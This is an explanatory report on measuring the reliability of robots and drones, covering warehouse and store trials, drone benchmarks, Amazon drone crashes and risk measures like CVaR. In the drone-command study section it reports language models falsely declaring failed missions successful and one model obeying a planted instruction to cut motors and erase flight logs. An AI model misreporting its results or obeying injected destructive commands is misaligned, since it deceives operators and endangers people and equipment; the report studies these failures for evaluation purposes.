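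Three weeks after the *Journal*'s report, Walmart committed about $6 billion to more automation from Symbotic, a maker of warehouse robots (EconoTimes, *Walmart Commits About $6 Billion to Expanded Symbotic Automation Agreement*, 2026). The deal covers 25 regional distribution centres (Peachey, *Walmart commits US$6bn to warehouse automation*, 2026). Walmart evidently expects the benefits to outweigh the problems, and it knows its own costs far better than outsiders do. But the purchase does not show how often the machines fail.

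### A day in a Shanghai convenience store

Humanoid robots have a much shorter record in commercial work. On 2 and 3 November 2026, the Chinese company AGIBOT ran six of its wheeled G2 humanoids for 24 hours in an ordinary convenience store in Shanghai and livestreamed the trial. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) describes them working as greeters, baristas, clerks and cleaners.

AGIBOT counted 1,730 completed tasks. Łysoń (2026), in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, gives part of the company's breakdown, including 683 occasions (39% of the total) on which a robot greeted or served a customer and 369 items fetched or delivered. A total that combines greetings with deliveries is a poor measure of reliability because the two differ so much in difficulty. Łysoń also questions how much of the work was truly autonomous. Answering that would require a count of how often a person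 helped or took control.

Two of the six robots did not meet AGIBOT's own performance criteria, according to InternetUA's *У Китаї шість роботів замінили працівників магазину на добу* (2026). When a full rubbish bin blocked its route, a cleaning robot left the shop instead of moving the bin, and did not return to its post. The other was supposed to check and restock the shelves, but it did not do enough on its own to notice and replace what customers had bought.

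The cleaning robot's departure is a failure that a person watching the trial would notice. The restocking robot's failure is easier to miss, because a robot that overlooks an empty shelf makes no attempt that could be recorded as failed. Its success rate per attempt could be 100% while the shelves stayed empty. To measure its performance, the shop would have to record every time a shelf needed restocking, whether or not the robot responded.

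## Drone missions in simulation, field tests and accident reports

When something goes wrong, a warehouse arm can usually stop and wait for a person, but a multirotor drone falls if it cuts its motors in flight. Its only options are to hover until the battery runs low, fly home or land. A crash can injure people below. It can also destroy the aircraft, which rules out the retries that corrected most of Robot A's failed picks.

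The steps of a flight also depend on one another. If a drone's position estimate is wrong, it will carry out every later step in the wrong place. As with the twenty-item orders, a mission usually fails more often than any one of its steps. Dietrich and colleagues measured the failure rate of simulated five-second quadrotor flights very precisely, but a whole mission has far more ways to fail than such a short manoeuvre.

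### Success by type of mission

In *AeroEval*, Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026) tested AeroGen, which uses a language model to write a drone's program from a mission description. They ran each of five missions ten times in simulation. They then added automatic checks that sent faulty programs back for correction, with up to 15 attempts per run.

| Mission | AeroGen alone | With checks |
|---|---|---|
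| Cable inspection | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Search and track | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delivery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Farm survey | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Radio tower inspection | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All missions | 34% | 88% |

AeroGen's average success rate of 34% includes one mission that it nearly always completed and another that it never completed. The checks raised the average to 88%, but four in ten radio tower inspections would still fail.

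Astu and colleagues checked both the program and a simulated flight. When they checked only the program, the delivery drone hit a building in 8 of 10 runs. The code was valid, but its straight path went through the building.

The 88% may be too high, because a run counts as a success when the checks accept it. The language model that judged the flights accepted 3 of the 12 flights that an expert had rejected, and 15 attempts create several chances for a faulty program to be accepted by mistake.

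In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had eleven language models command simulated drones directly. The models called functions such as "take off" or "fly to this point", while a conventional autopilot kept the aircraft stable. Each model flew eight missions five times on each of two open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4.

The models nearly always succeeded at taking off and landing, flying to a point and changing an autopilot setting. They differed mainly on two missions: uploading a flight plan and flying it, and flying out and returning to the launch point. On PX4, three models completed the flight-plan mission every time and three never did.

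Overall, the models passed 25 of the 45 scored flight-plan trials on PX4. Thirteen of the 20 failures traced to the testers' own mission software, which accepted the plan and reported that the mission had started, but did not fly it. The model's plan was correct in 11 of those 13 trials, and if those plans had flown successfully, the success rate would have been 80% instead of 56%. The 80% figure is fairer for comparing language models, but an operator of the whole system would have experienced the 56% rate.

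The definition of success mattered even more for the simplest mission, which asked for a climb to 20 metres, a hold of about ten seconds and a landing. All 110 trials passed when only the altitude and the landing counted, but the drone held for the requested time, give or take two seconds, in only 26. A language model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another function call. If the hold time also counts, the number of models that pass at least 90% of the routine missions falls from eight to one on ArduPilot and from seven to three on PX4.

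In the largest group of failures, which comprised 20 trials, a movement function returned "success" as soon as the autopilot accepted a command, so the model sent its next command before the drone had arrived.

The models often reported success when they had failed. Of the 1,037 scored trials in the study, including 27 on real aircraft, 124 failed, and the model reported 62 of those as successes. One model declared its mission complete while giving a position 1,209 metres from the launch point. Counting only the failures that the models reported would give a failure rate of 6% instead of 12%.

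The pass rates are also somewhat inflated. After fixing faults in their software, Ramos Silva and Burke flew some failed trials again and used the new results, but they always kept a pass. When they repeated 17 trials that had passed, 3 failed.

One mission tested whether a model would obey a planted instruction to cut the motors and erase the flight logs. Grok 4.20 cut the motors in all ten trials with its reasoning mode off and refused in every trial with it on. Only one other trial in the main campaign ended with a destructive command. The drones were on the ground, so none crashed. An average over the eleven models would have suggested that all of them occasionally fail this test, when one model is almost certain to fail it.

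### Collisions counted apart from success

*Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents *MissionBench*, a set of simulated drone missions. A collision does not end a mission, so a drone can hit things and still complete it. *MissionBench* therefore has a separate collision rate, the share of steps in which the drone hits something. The main test covers 22 models that process both images and text, with three runs of each of 30 missions.

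| Pilot | Missions completed | Steps with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini Robotics 1.6 | 32.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Random movements | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| People with keyboard control | 84.4% | 0.0% |

The two Gemini models completed almost the same share of missions, and the gap is well within the variation between runs, but the difference in collisions is not small. Gemini 3.1 Pro used roughly 9 of the 20 steps allowed in most missions. If its collisions were independent, it would hit something in about a third of missions, compared with 1% to 2% for Gemini Robotics 1.6, which used about 15 steps. Collisions probably cluster, because a drone that has flown into a wall may keep pushing against it, so the true share for Gemini 3.1 Pro could be much lower. Counting the missions with at least one collision would settle this, and that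 count would be more useful for real flights, which may end at the first impact.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's average also depends on the mix of missions. It completed 48% of the missions to find information, such as a number plate, 33% of patrols, 19% of inspections and none of the missions that required a physical action, such as dropping a package. In the physical missions, it covered 86% of the distance to the target on average. More than half of the test missions are of the first type. If the four types had equal weight, its success rate would be 25%.

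In *HUGE-Bench*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs as drone pilots in simulated copies of four real places and measured the share of flights with at least one collision. OpenVLA had the lowest rate, 0.3%, but on average it made only 12% of the progress its tasks required. A drone that spins in place rarely hits anything, so a low collision rate is meaningful only alongside a measure of progress. π0 and π0.5 both made more than 60% of the required progress and collided in 1.1% and 1.8% of flights. Even if these rates cover all 887 test flights, they amount to about 10 and 16 flights with collisions, too few to show which policy is safer.

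### How close the drone comes to an obstacle

Collision counts do not distinguish between a flight that misses a wall by ten centimetres and one that misses it by ten metres. The UAV (unmanned aerial vehicle) Testing Competition, which began in 2024, uses a finer measure, the drone's distance from obstacles. Entrants write programs that place box-shaped obstacles near a simulated drone's route, aiming to bring the drone dangerously close to one. The drone flies the route using PX4-Avoidance, a camera-based obstacle-avoidance system.

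The main measurement is minimum clearance, the shortest distance between the drone and any obstacle during the flight:

c = the minimum over t of d(t),

where d(t) is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time t. It is a graded worst-case measure, because one close approach determines the result however safe the rest of the flight was. A flight earns the entrant 5 points if c is below 0.25 metres, 2 points if it is between 0.25 and 1 metre, 1 point if it is between 1 and 1.5 metres, and nothing otherwise. The organisers average the points over three simulated flights and calculate

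score = 10 × average points / (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes).

A layout with two obstacles scores 6.25 if the drone comes within 0.25 metres of one on every two-minute flight. With four obstacles, the same result would score only 1.56, so entrants gain little by adding more.

If a test records how close the drone came to an obstacle, the tester can use tail metrics, which would add nothing to pass-or-fail results. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, simulated 2,716 random layouts, and the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 265 of them, about a tenth. If a closer approach counts as worse, 1.5 metres is roughly the value at risk at τ = 0.9 for those layouts.

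The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict clearance and used it to choose layouts for three competition routes. In simulation, 375 of the 900 layouts chosen this way (42%) brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. The network was much less accurate on routes that crossed the obstacle area several times, because it had learned from a route with a single straight segment. Its typical error on those routes was about 1.4 metres, nearly as large as the 1.5-metre threshold, so the full simulations remained necessary.

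Averaging can still hide a near miss. Shrinah and colleagues average a layout's minimum clearance over three flights to confirm that it is dangerous. If the minimum clearance is 0.1 metres on one flight and 3 metres on the other two, the average is about 2 metres, and the layout does not count as dangerous. The average points score, 1.67, does reflect the close pass.

Clearance also misses failures that do not involve obstacles. In 73 of the 900 guided simulations, the drone did not finish within 500 seconds. A real drone stuck at a safe distance from every obstacle would still run out of battery.

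### Commands that arrive at the wrong moment

In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) describe failures that depended on timing. Their method, SaFUZZ, is a form of fuzzing, in which software generates many variations of a test to provoke failures. They applied it to Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system with conventional software they had developed over eight years. SaFUZZ changed the drone's flight mode at different moments, for example by simulating a pilot taking manual control, and varied conditions such as wind and GPS noise.

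Only 77 of 11,160 simulated flights failed, or 0.7%. But in further tests around one of these failures, when a pilot asked for manual control within a second of the start of takeoff, the drone ignored the request in all 20 runs. It ignored 65% of requests made between one and five seconds after the start, and none made later.

The 65% was an average of two extremes. During takeoff, the autopilot starts in a stabilising mode and then switches to autonomous flight. It ignored every request that came before the switch and carried out every one that came after, which nobody on the team had known.

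Chambers and colleagues grouped the failures into eleven kinds. Seven were faults in how Drone Response handled mode changes, one was a fault in the PX4 autopilot, and three were mistakes in the software that judged the tests, so the 0.7% includes some false alarms. Over 18 months, the developers had found only one of the genuine faults by other means, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

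The researchers then tried to reproduce six of the faults on a real six-rotor drone, and four occurred:

- The drone ignored a command to land while hovering and flew on to its next waypoint.
- It ignored a pilot's request for manual control during takeoff.
- It ignored a command to return home during takeoff.
- It switched rapidly between landing and autonomous flight and nearly crashed, until the pilot took over and saved it.

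None of the four would appear in a record of crashes alone. The last needed an intervention, and the other three would be dangerous mainly if a pilot had to abort the flight.

The two faults that did not reappear both involved a geofence, a boundary the drone is not supposed to cross, which suggests that the simulator models geofences poorly. Four of the six faults did reappear, but a sample this small is consistent with anywhere from 22% to 96% of such faults reappearing in real flights. The researchers left out one fault because they could not control GPS noise outdoors and another because testing it could have caused a crash. Field tests of this kind tend to omit some of the most dangerous failures. They also cannot reveal faults the simulator never produced.

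### Two Amazon drones that shut down in the air

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the first drone was about to land when it cut power to its six propellers at about 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet (56 metres).

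The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the record copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg, which reviewed NTSB documents, reports that the drones estimated their height with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Faulty readings made the software register the drones as already on the ground, so it shut off the propellers. The update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and Bloomberg reports light rain during the flights.

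However, Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The accounts agree on the false altitude and the software update, but the role of rain is unclear.

They also do not establish whether a different design would have prevented the crashes. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs called squat switches, which detected contact with the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the MK27 confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the switches might have prevented the crashes.

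Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. It said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now used several sensor inputs to keep a faulty lidar reading from causing an accident. It also said the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Amazon's changes, including some to altitude sensing, in March 2025.

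If each of the three sensors in the older design had an independent 1% chance of falsely indicating a landing, at least two would be wrong together about 0.03% of the time. If some condition always caused the lidar to give a false landing signal, a false landing detection would still require an error by at least one of the two switches, which would happen about 2% of the time. Other combinations of sensors could give similar protection, as long as the same rain, dust or software fault does not affect all of them.

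### How a fleet average hides a shared fault

The Oregon crashes are an example of common-cause failure, since both drones ran the same software and flew in the same place within minutes of each other.

A fleet's average failure rate does not show the risk of drones failing together. Suppose a bad condition occurs on a share b of days, and each drone flying on such a day fails independently with probability f and never fails otherwise. Each drone then has an average failure rate of bf, and two drones flying on the same day both fail with probability bf². If each drone encountered the bad condition independently, that probability would be (bf)², with the same average failure rate.

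The next table compares two invented fleets of 50 drones. Each drone flies once a day and has a 0.1% chance of failure per flight. Failures are independent in one fleet, while in the other, a condition that occurs on 0.1% of days brings down every drone.

| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses per day | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Days with at least one loss | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Average loss on the worst 0.1% of days | 2 drones | 50 drones |

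The last row gives the conditional value at risk, at τ = 0.999, of the number of drones lost in a day. Both fleets lose the same number on average, but this value is 25 times as high for the fleet whose losses share a cause.

That fleet would also look safer most of the time, because it has a 69% chance of completing a year, or 18,250 flights, without a loss. After such a year, an analyst who treated the flights as independent would conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.016%, when the true rate is 0.1%. Counting each day as one test instead would give an upper limit of 0.8% for the share of bad days. Many flights on one dry day with one version of the software provide little evidence of how the fleet will perform in the next storm or after the next update.

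### Later incidents and what carries over to learned policies

Two more MK30s crashed within minutes of each other on 1 October 2025. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that both hit the boom of the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The NTSB narrative reposted by Adam Report (2025) lists a commercial cargo flight, so these were not test flights. According to Flying, the AOPA, a US pilots' association, argued that the crashes seemed to indicate a "systemic problem". The shared conditions this time included an obstacle, the crane, and even drones with separately written software could have hit it if none of them detected cranes reliably.

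On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone struck an overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, after completing a delivery. Amazon told Fox Business that the drone then made an automatic emergency landing (*Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*). Amazon had tested that landing procedure in Oregon in February 2025, with a cart deliberately placed in the delivery area and another drone flying overhead. The MK30 used in the test was substantially damaged, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Counting such tests together with delivery accidents would be misleading, and an accident rate can't be calculated from a list of incidents without the number of flights.

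Other accidents stemmed from conventional software. In March 2025, a Pelican, an autonomous aircraft made by Pyka, landed hard in California after a software error switched it into a mode for aborting takeoff, according to the NTSB record in RecallCheck's *PYKA INC PELICAN*. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) traced a drone crash near a Coventry hospital to a software bug combined with a loss of synchronisation between two pilots' controllers. The drone was on its sixth flight in a row.

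These accidents, like the Drone Response faults, are not evidence of how often a VLA would crash. The investigators blame altitude readings, flight modes and controller settings, not a neural network's choice of movement. The takeoff fault in Drone Response occurred every time in one mode and never in the other, so a few runs were enough to locate it. But learned policies often fail only some of the time from the same starting state, so a similar search would need many runs of each condition.

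The risk of common-cause failure also applies to drones that run copies of the same trained network. Varying when an event happens, as well as what happens, is useful in testing them too. SaFUZZ injects events and checks how the drone responds, so a tester could use much the same procedure on a learned policy.

A learned policy may also depend on conventional software beneath it. On Drone Response, a VLA could not have prevented the system from ignoring a pilot during takeoff. In the drone command trials, by contrast, conventional software protected the aircraft. A language model ordered the drone to fly outside its geofence in 62 trials, and the server refused every time. If those trials were independent, they would still allow a failure rate of up to 4.7%, but the check applies a fixed rule that engineers can inspect and test directly.

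## Deciding by the average or by the tail

Over thousands of picks, a warehouse robot's total output is its average output per pick multiplied by the number of picks, and the same is true of the help it needs. The average is therefore usually the right number to decide by for low-stakes, repeated tasks whose failures a person can quickly fix. Serious failures still count, but only by what they add to the total.

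### The case for the average

Suppose a robot makes 10,000 picks a day and fails 2% of them, and a person needs 20 seconds to fix each failure. Fixing the failures takes about 67 minutes a day on average. If the failures are independent, the total will be between about 58 and 76 minutes on 95% of days, so a manager can plan staffing around it.

Choosing the policy with the highest success rate in its worst condition can make the overall result worse. Suppose one pick in 10,000 involves a torn bag. Policy C succeeds in 98% of ordinary picks and never with torn bags, while policy D succeeds in 96% of ordinary picks and 60% of those with torn bags. D does far better in the worst condition, but over 10,000 picks it fails on about 200 more ordinary items than C and picks less than one more torn bag on average.

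Worst-condition success also depends on which conditions the tester includes. A tester who covers the camera lens will probably get a worst-condition success near zero for every policy that needs the camera. In LIBERO-RIG, leaving out changes to the control rate would have moved Cosmos Policy from fifth place to first. Averages also depend on how the tester weights the conditions, but a site can measure those weights by counting how often each condition occurs there.

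Later records can also be used to check forecasts of an average. If two engineers forecast the mean daily cost of failures, a manager can add up each engineer's squared errors, and in the long run the one who forecasts the true mean will have the lower total. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, note that no scoring rule of this kind exists for conditional value at risk (CVaR) on its own. They prove that only the mean and the median shortfall both have such a rule and satisfy their economic axioms. Median shortfall is the median of the losses in the tail, whereas CVaR is their mean.

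Kou and Peng also warn against too much sensitivity to the tail. A car could kill anyone who walks on a street. If death counts as an infinite loss, the CVaR of walking is infinite, and anyone deciding by it would never go out. But the mean is infinite as well, so the example is an argument against infinite losses as much as against CVaR.

### Two policies over 10,000 picks

In the next example, successful picks need no human help, and most failures need 20 seconds of it. But two of policy B's failures each stop the line for 30 minutes and occupy a person the whole time.

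| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed picks | 200 | 100 |
| Success rate | 98% | 99% |
| Total cost | 4,000 s | 5,560 s |
| Average cost per pick | 0.40 s | 0.56 s |
| Value at risk (VaR) at τ = 0.99 | 20 s | 0 s |
| CVaR at τ = 0.99 | 20 s | 55.6 s |

B has a higher success rate than A but also a higher average cost. Comparing average costs shows this without any tail metric. CVaR adds information about how much of the cost comes from the worst picks. The worst 1% of picks accounts for half of A's cost and all of B's, and two picks account for 65% of B's.

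The other tail metrics are less helpful here. VaR at 0.99 favours B because 99% of its picks cause no delay. Median shortfall at the same level is 20 seconds for both policies, so it does not reflect the two stoppages.

The ranking by cost is much less certain than the ranking by success. A gap of 100 failures is far too large to be chance, but two stoppages in 10,000 picks are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2 per 10,000. B costs more than A only if it causes more than about 1.1 stoppages per 10,000 picks. If its true rate is two, a repeat of the test would have at most one stoppage 41% of the time, and B would then usually look cheaper. A buyer would learn more by looking for the cause of the stoppages than by running another 10,000 ordinary picks.

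The result also depends on the unit used to measure losses. If a stopped line leaves ten people idle, each stoppage wastes five hours of labour, and B's total rises to about 38,000 seconds of working time.

### Where average cost falls short

Deciding by the average allows many small savings to outweigh a severe loss. A policy that saves 0.2 seconds per pick saves about 200 hours a year at 10,000 picks a day. If a crushed hand is counted as equivalent to any finite number of lost hours, enough saved time would justify it. A manager who would reject that trade no matter how much time it saved needs a separate limit on injuries.

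An average from a test also applies only to a similar mix of conditions. Suppose both of B's stoppages involved shrink-wrapped bundles, which made up 0.1% of the test items. At a site where they make up 1%, B would cause about 20 stoppages per 10,000 picks and cost roughly nine times as much as A, if A's failures do not depend on the item. When the mix is unknown, a manager can calculate each policy's average cost for every plausible mix and compare the policies by their highest average. If every mix is plausible, this is the same as comparing them by their average cost in the worst condition.

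There may also be too few decisions for losses to even out. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second choice saves more people on average, but Thoma thinks a person can prefer the certain rescue without being irrational or immoral.

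Thoma argues that the answer changes for a designer or regulator whose decision governs many such choices. Over 100 independent emergencies, the certain option saves 100 people. The gamble saves about 150 on average and has only a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. A manufacturer may therefore have good reason to decide by the average even when a customer with one robot does not.

The argument fails if the outcomes of the gambles share a cause, as failures in a drone fleet can. If one hidden fault decided all 100 outcomes, the centre would have a 50% chance of saving nobody.

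### Majumdar and Pavone's axioms

Majumdar and Pavone ask what properties any sensible measure of a robot's risk should have. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit money to cover the costs of operating the robot. The costs Z are uncertain, and the deposit ρ(Z) is the agency's measure of the risk. They propose six axioms that ρ should satisfy.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning for the deposit |
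|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome | A robot that never costs more than another needs no larger a deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A fixed fee of 100 adds exactly 100 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits |
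| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | Robots that do badly at the same time get no discount |
| Law invariance | ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ have the same distribution | Only the amounts and their probabilities matter |

The axioms rule out a popular measure, the mean plus the variance. Suppose one controller incurs costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations, and another incurs costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same four. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, because its lower cost in the first situation increases the variance by more than it reduces the mean.

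VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity, which it violated in the earlier example of two robots that each had a 4% chance of a breakdown. If a shared fault made both robots always break down together, CVaR at 0.95 for the pair would rise from 103 to 160, the sum of their separate values, as comonotone additivity requires. But VaR for the pair would fall from 100 to zero.

The average, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms. Every measure that satisfies them is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels of τ, where CVaR is the mean at τ = 0 and the worst case at τ = 1. For example, a measure that gives half its weight to the mean and half to CVaR at 0.99 is permitted, and comes to 10.2 seconds for policy A and 28.1 seconds for policy B. The axioms therefore exclude some inconsistent ways of combining the average and the tail, but leave the user to decide how much weight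 to give each.

Majumdar and Pavone call these measures distortion risk metrics. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the narrower name "coherent distortion risk measures", because distortion measures, including VaR, are not always subadditive.

### Objections to the axioms

Subadditivity is the most disputed of the six axioms. *Expected Shortfall*, which defends CVaR under another name, argues that risks add up in full only when the same events can trigger them together, and that no sensible set of axioms could allow the combined risk to exceed the sum of the separate risks. Kou and Peng reply that a merger can create risk, as they say Bank of America's purchase of Merrill Lynch did in 2008, and that splitting up a company can stop one unit's losses from bankrupting the rest.

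Robots working together can also create a new risk, since two arms in one workspace can collide. The axiom still holds, because it concerns the sum of two given costs and a collision adds a third. But an agency that certified each arm separately and added the deposits could require too small a total.

Kou and Peng also argue that VaR is subadditive in most situations that matter, and that one well-known counterexample disappears at levels above 98%. That is less reassuring for robots with rare, expensive breakdowns. In the two-robot example, setting τ to 0.97 removes the problem if the chance of breakdown is 4%, but not if it is 2%. For yes-or-no events such as collisions, however, the size of the loss beyond the threshold doesn't matter. Majumdar and Pavone accept that limits on the probability of such events, which are closely related to VaR, suit them well. Akella and colleagues also conclude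 that VaR is appropriate for some tasks.

Law invariance has a drawback that matters more for brittle policies. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains that law invariance is appealing because a tester can estimate a law-invariant measure from observed losses alone. But if every failure causes the same loss, such a measure requires the same deposit for Robots A and B from the opening comparison, even though only B's failures all involve one item type. To tell the robots apart, a tester has to group the results by condition first.

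Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity apply to low-level control. A humanoid's cost function might combine how far its torso leans and how far its gaze is from a target. The robot cannot do one of these without the other, so comparing their joint risk with their separate risks may not be meaningful.

They also point out that a limit on CVaR can give inconsistent decisions when decisions are made in stages. Suppose a site accepts a job only if the CVaR of human help at τ = 0.5 is at most 60 seconds. Half of all shifts handle plain boxes, which always need 60 seconds. The other half handle mixed boxes, of which a quarter need 100 seconds and the rest 20. CVaR is 60 seconds on either kind of shift, so the manager would accept the job once the kind of shift was known. Before that, the worst half of all jobs consists of the 100-second jobs and most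 of the 60-second ones, and CVaR is 70 seconds, so the manager would turn down a job that is certain to become acceptable later.

Majumdar and Pavone fix this by applying the measure one stage at a time, working back from the end. In the example, this gives 60 seconds at every stage. They concede that the result of many nested steps is harder to interpret than one CVaR of the total cost.

Planning with CVaR can also take much more computing. In a simulated stormwater system described in *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), finding a control plan took 136 hours with CVaR and 10 minutes with exponential utility, a measure that fails three of the six axioms. The computing time is a problem when a robot has to choose its actions by CVaR, but not when a tester calculates CVaR once from recorded costs.

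### Failed tasks and dangerous failures

Safety engineers classify failures by whether they can hurt someone. If a robot stops because a person has stepped too close, it has failed its task, but its protective system has worked. *PhAIL*, which measures productivity, counts a safety stop as a hard failure. Conversely, a robot arm can complete its task dangerously, for example by swinging past a worker's head while delivering an item on time.

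Protection often comes from separate functions that can override the policy, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these functions from a to e. A function at level d averages at least one but fewer than ten dangerous failures per ten million hours. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, made level d the default, and the 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions.

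These figures apply to the protective function, not to the policy. Amazon's Stow robot would have about 17 defects an hour at full speed, but a dropped toy is not a failure of its emergency stop. A robot can therefore meet level d while doing its job badly, and its policy's success rate is no evidence that it meets level d.

Stopping is not always safe for a drone, as Amazon's two crashes in Oregon showed. SORA, a method that a group of national aviation authorities developed for assessing drone operations, has a target of no more than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours.

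Whether a drone meets that target depends on where it flies. Over nearly empty land, where one crash in 10,000 might kill somebody, a drone could crash once every 100 hours and still meet it, though that would be a terrible record for a delivery service. Over a crowd, where one crash in ten might kill somebody, the same target allows only one crash per 100,000 hours.

Both targets are averages over time, but each covers a single kind of harm, so faster work cannot make up for missing either one. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando applies the same principle to the whole decision to deploy a robot. The robot must pass separate checks on safety, security, governance, software updates and the limits of the site, and failing any one blocks deployment however well it performs its tasks. Ando leaves each field to set its own thresholds.

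Ordinary test runs cannot show that a robot meets a very low failure target. Showing with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once per million hours takes about three million hours of operation without one. Fifty drones flying eight hours a day would need more than 20 years. Engineers rely instead on duplicate channels, self-checks, limits on where people can be, and failure data for components. A neural network has no comparable failure data, which is a strong reason to keep protective functions outside the policy.

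### What an evaluation report should contain

To choose between policies, a buyer needs the result of every rollout, with its condition, starting state, duration, retries and interventions. Each policy should be tested from the same starting states. The report should give the success rate, the average cost, CVaR at a stated τ, and the method for converting delay, damage and human help into one unit of cost. The tail should cover a smaller share of rollouts than the share in which anything went wrong. If the buyer picks the best of several policies, the confidence intervals need the correction that Vincent and colleagues describe.

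Approving a site requires results weighted by that site's mix of conditions. For each important condition, the report should show the number of rollouts and an upper bound on the failure rate. It should also count the requests that the robot refused. It should list the evidence for each protective function separately, so that a good success rate cannot make up for a missing test. The report should also identify the software version, because an update can invalidate earlier results.

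Ando calls the conditions in which a robot may work its site envelope. These include lighting, obstacles, network quality, workflow rules and the objects the policy can recognise. A report should state how quickly the robot detects that it has left this envelope and what it does next. Ando also proposes a short evidence card for research papers, on which researchers enter "not measured" for anything they did not test. This would take little effort and would stop readers from assuming that a missing result is a good one. Nobody has yet shown on a large scale that such profiles predict later interventions or downtime, and Ando suggests testing whether they do.

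Deciding how many people should back up a group of robots requires knowing when interventions happen and how long each one lasts, as well as the average amount of help needed. Suppose 20 robots on separate lines each make 300 picks an hour. With policy A, they need a total of 40 minutes of help an hour, 20 seconds at a time, and one person can usually keep up. With policy B, they need about 56 minutes, which is still less than one person's hour, but some stoppages take half an hour to fix. By the end of one of these, about 15 of the other 19 robots will have failed a pick and be waiting for help.

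A second person would help, but B's robots would cause 1.2 stoppages an hour, and if these came at random, two or more would overlap about 12% of the time. The report should therefore give the longest queue of waiting robots. Ando notes that a system with few collisions may still depend on a trained engineer to restart it repeatedly, and a new site may not have one, so the report should also list the skills each kind of intervention requires.
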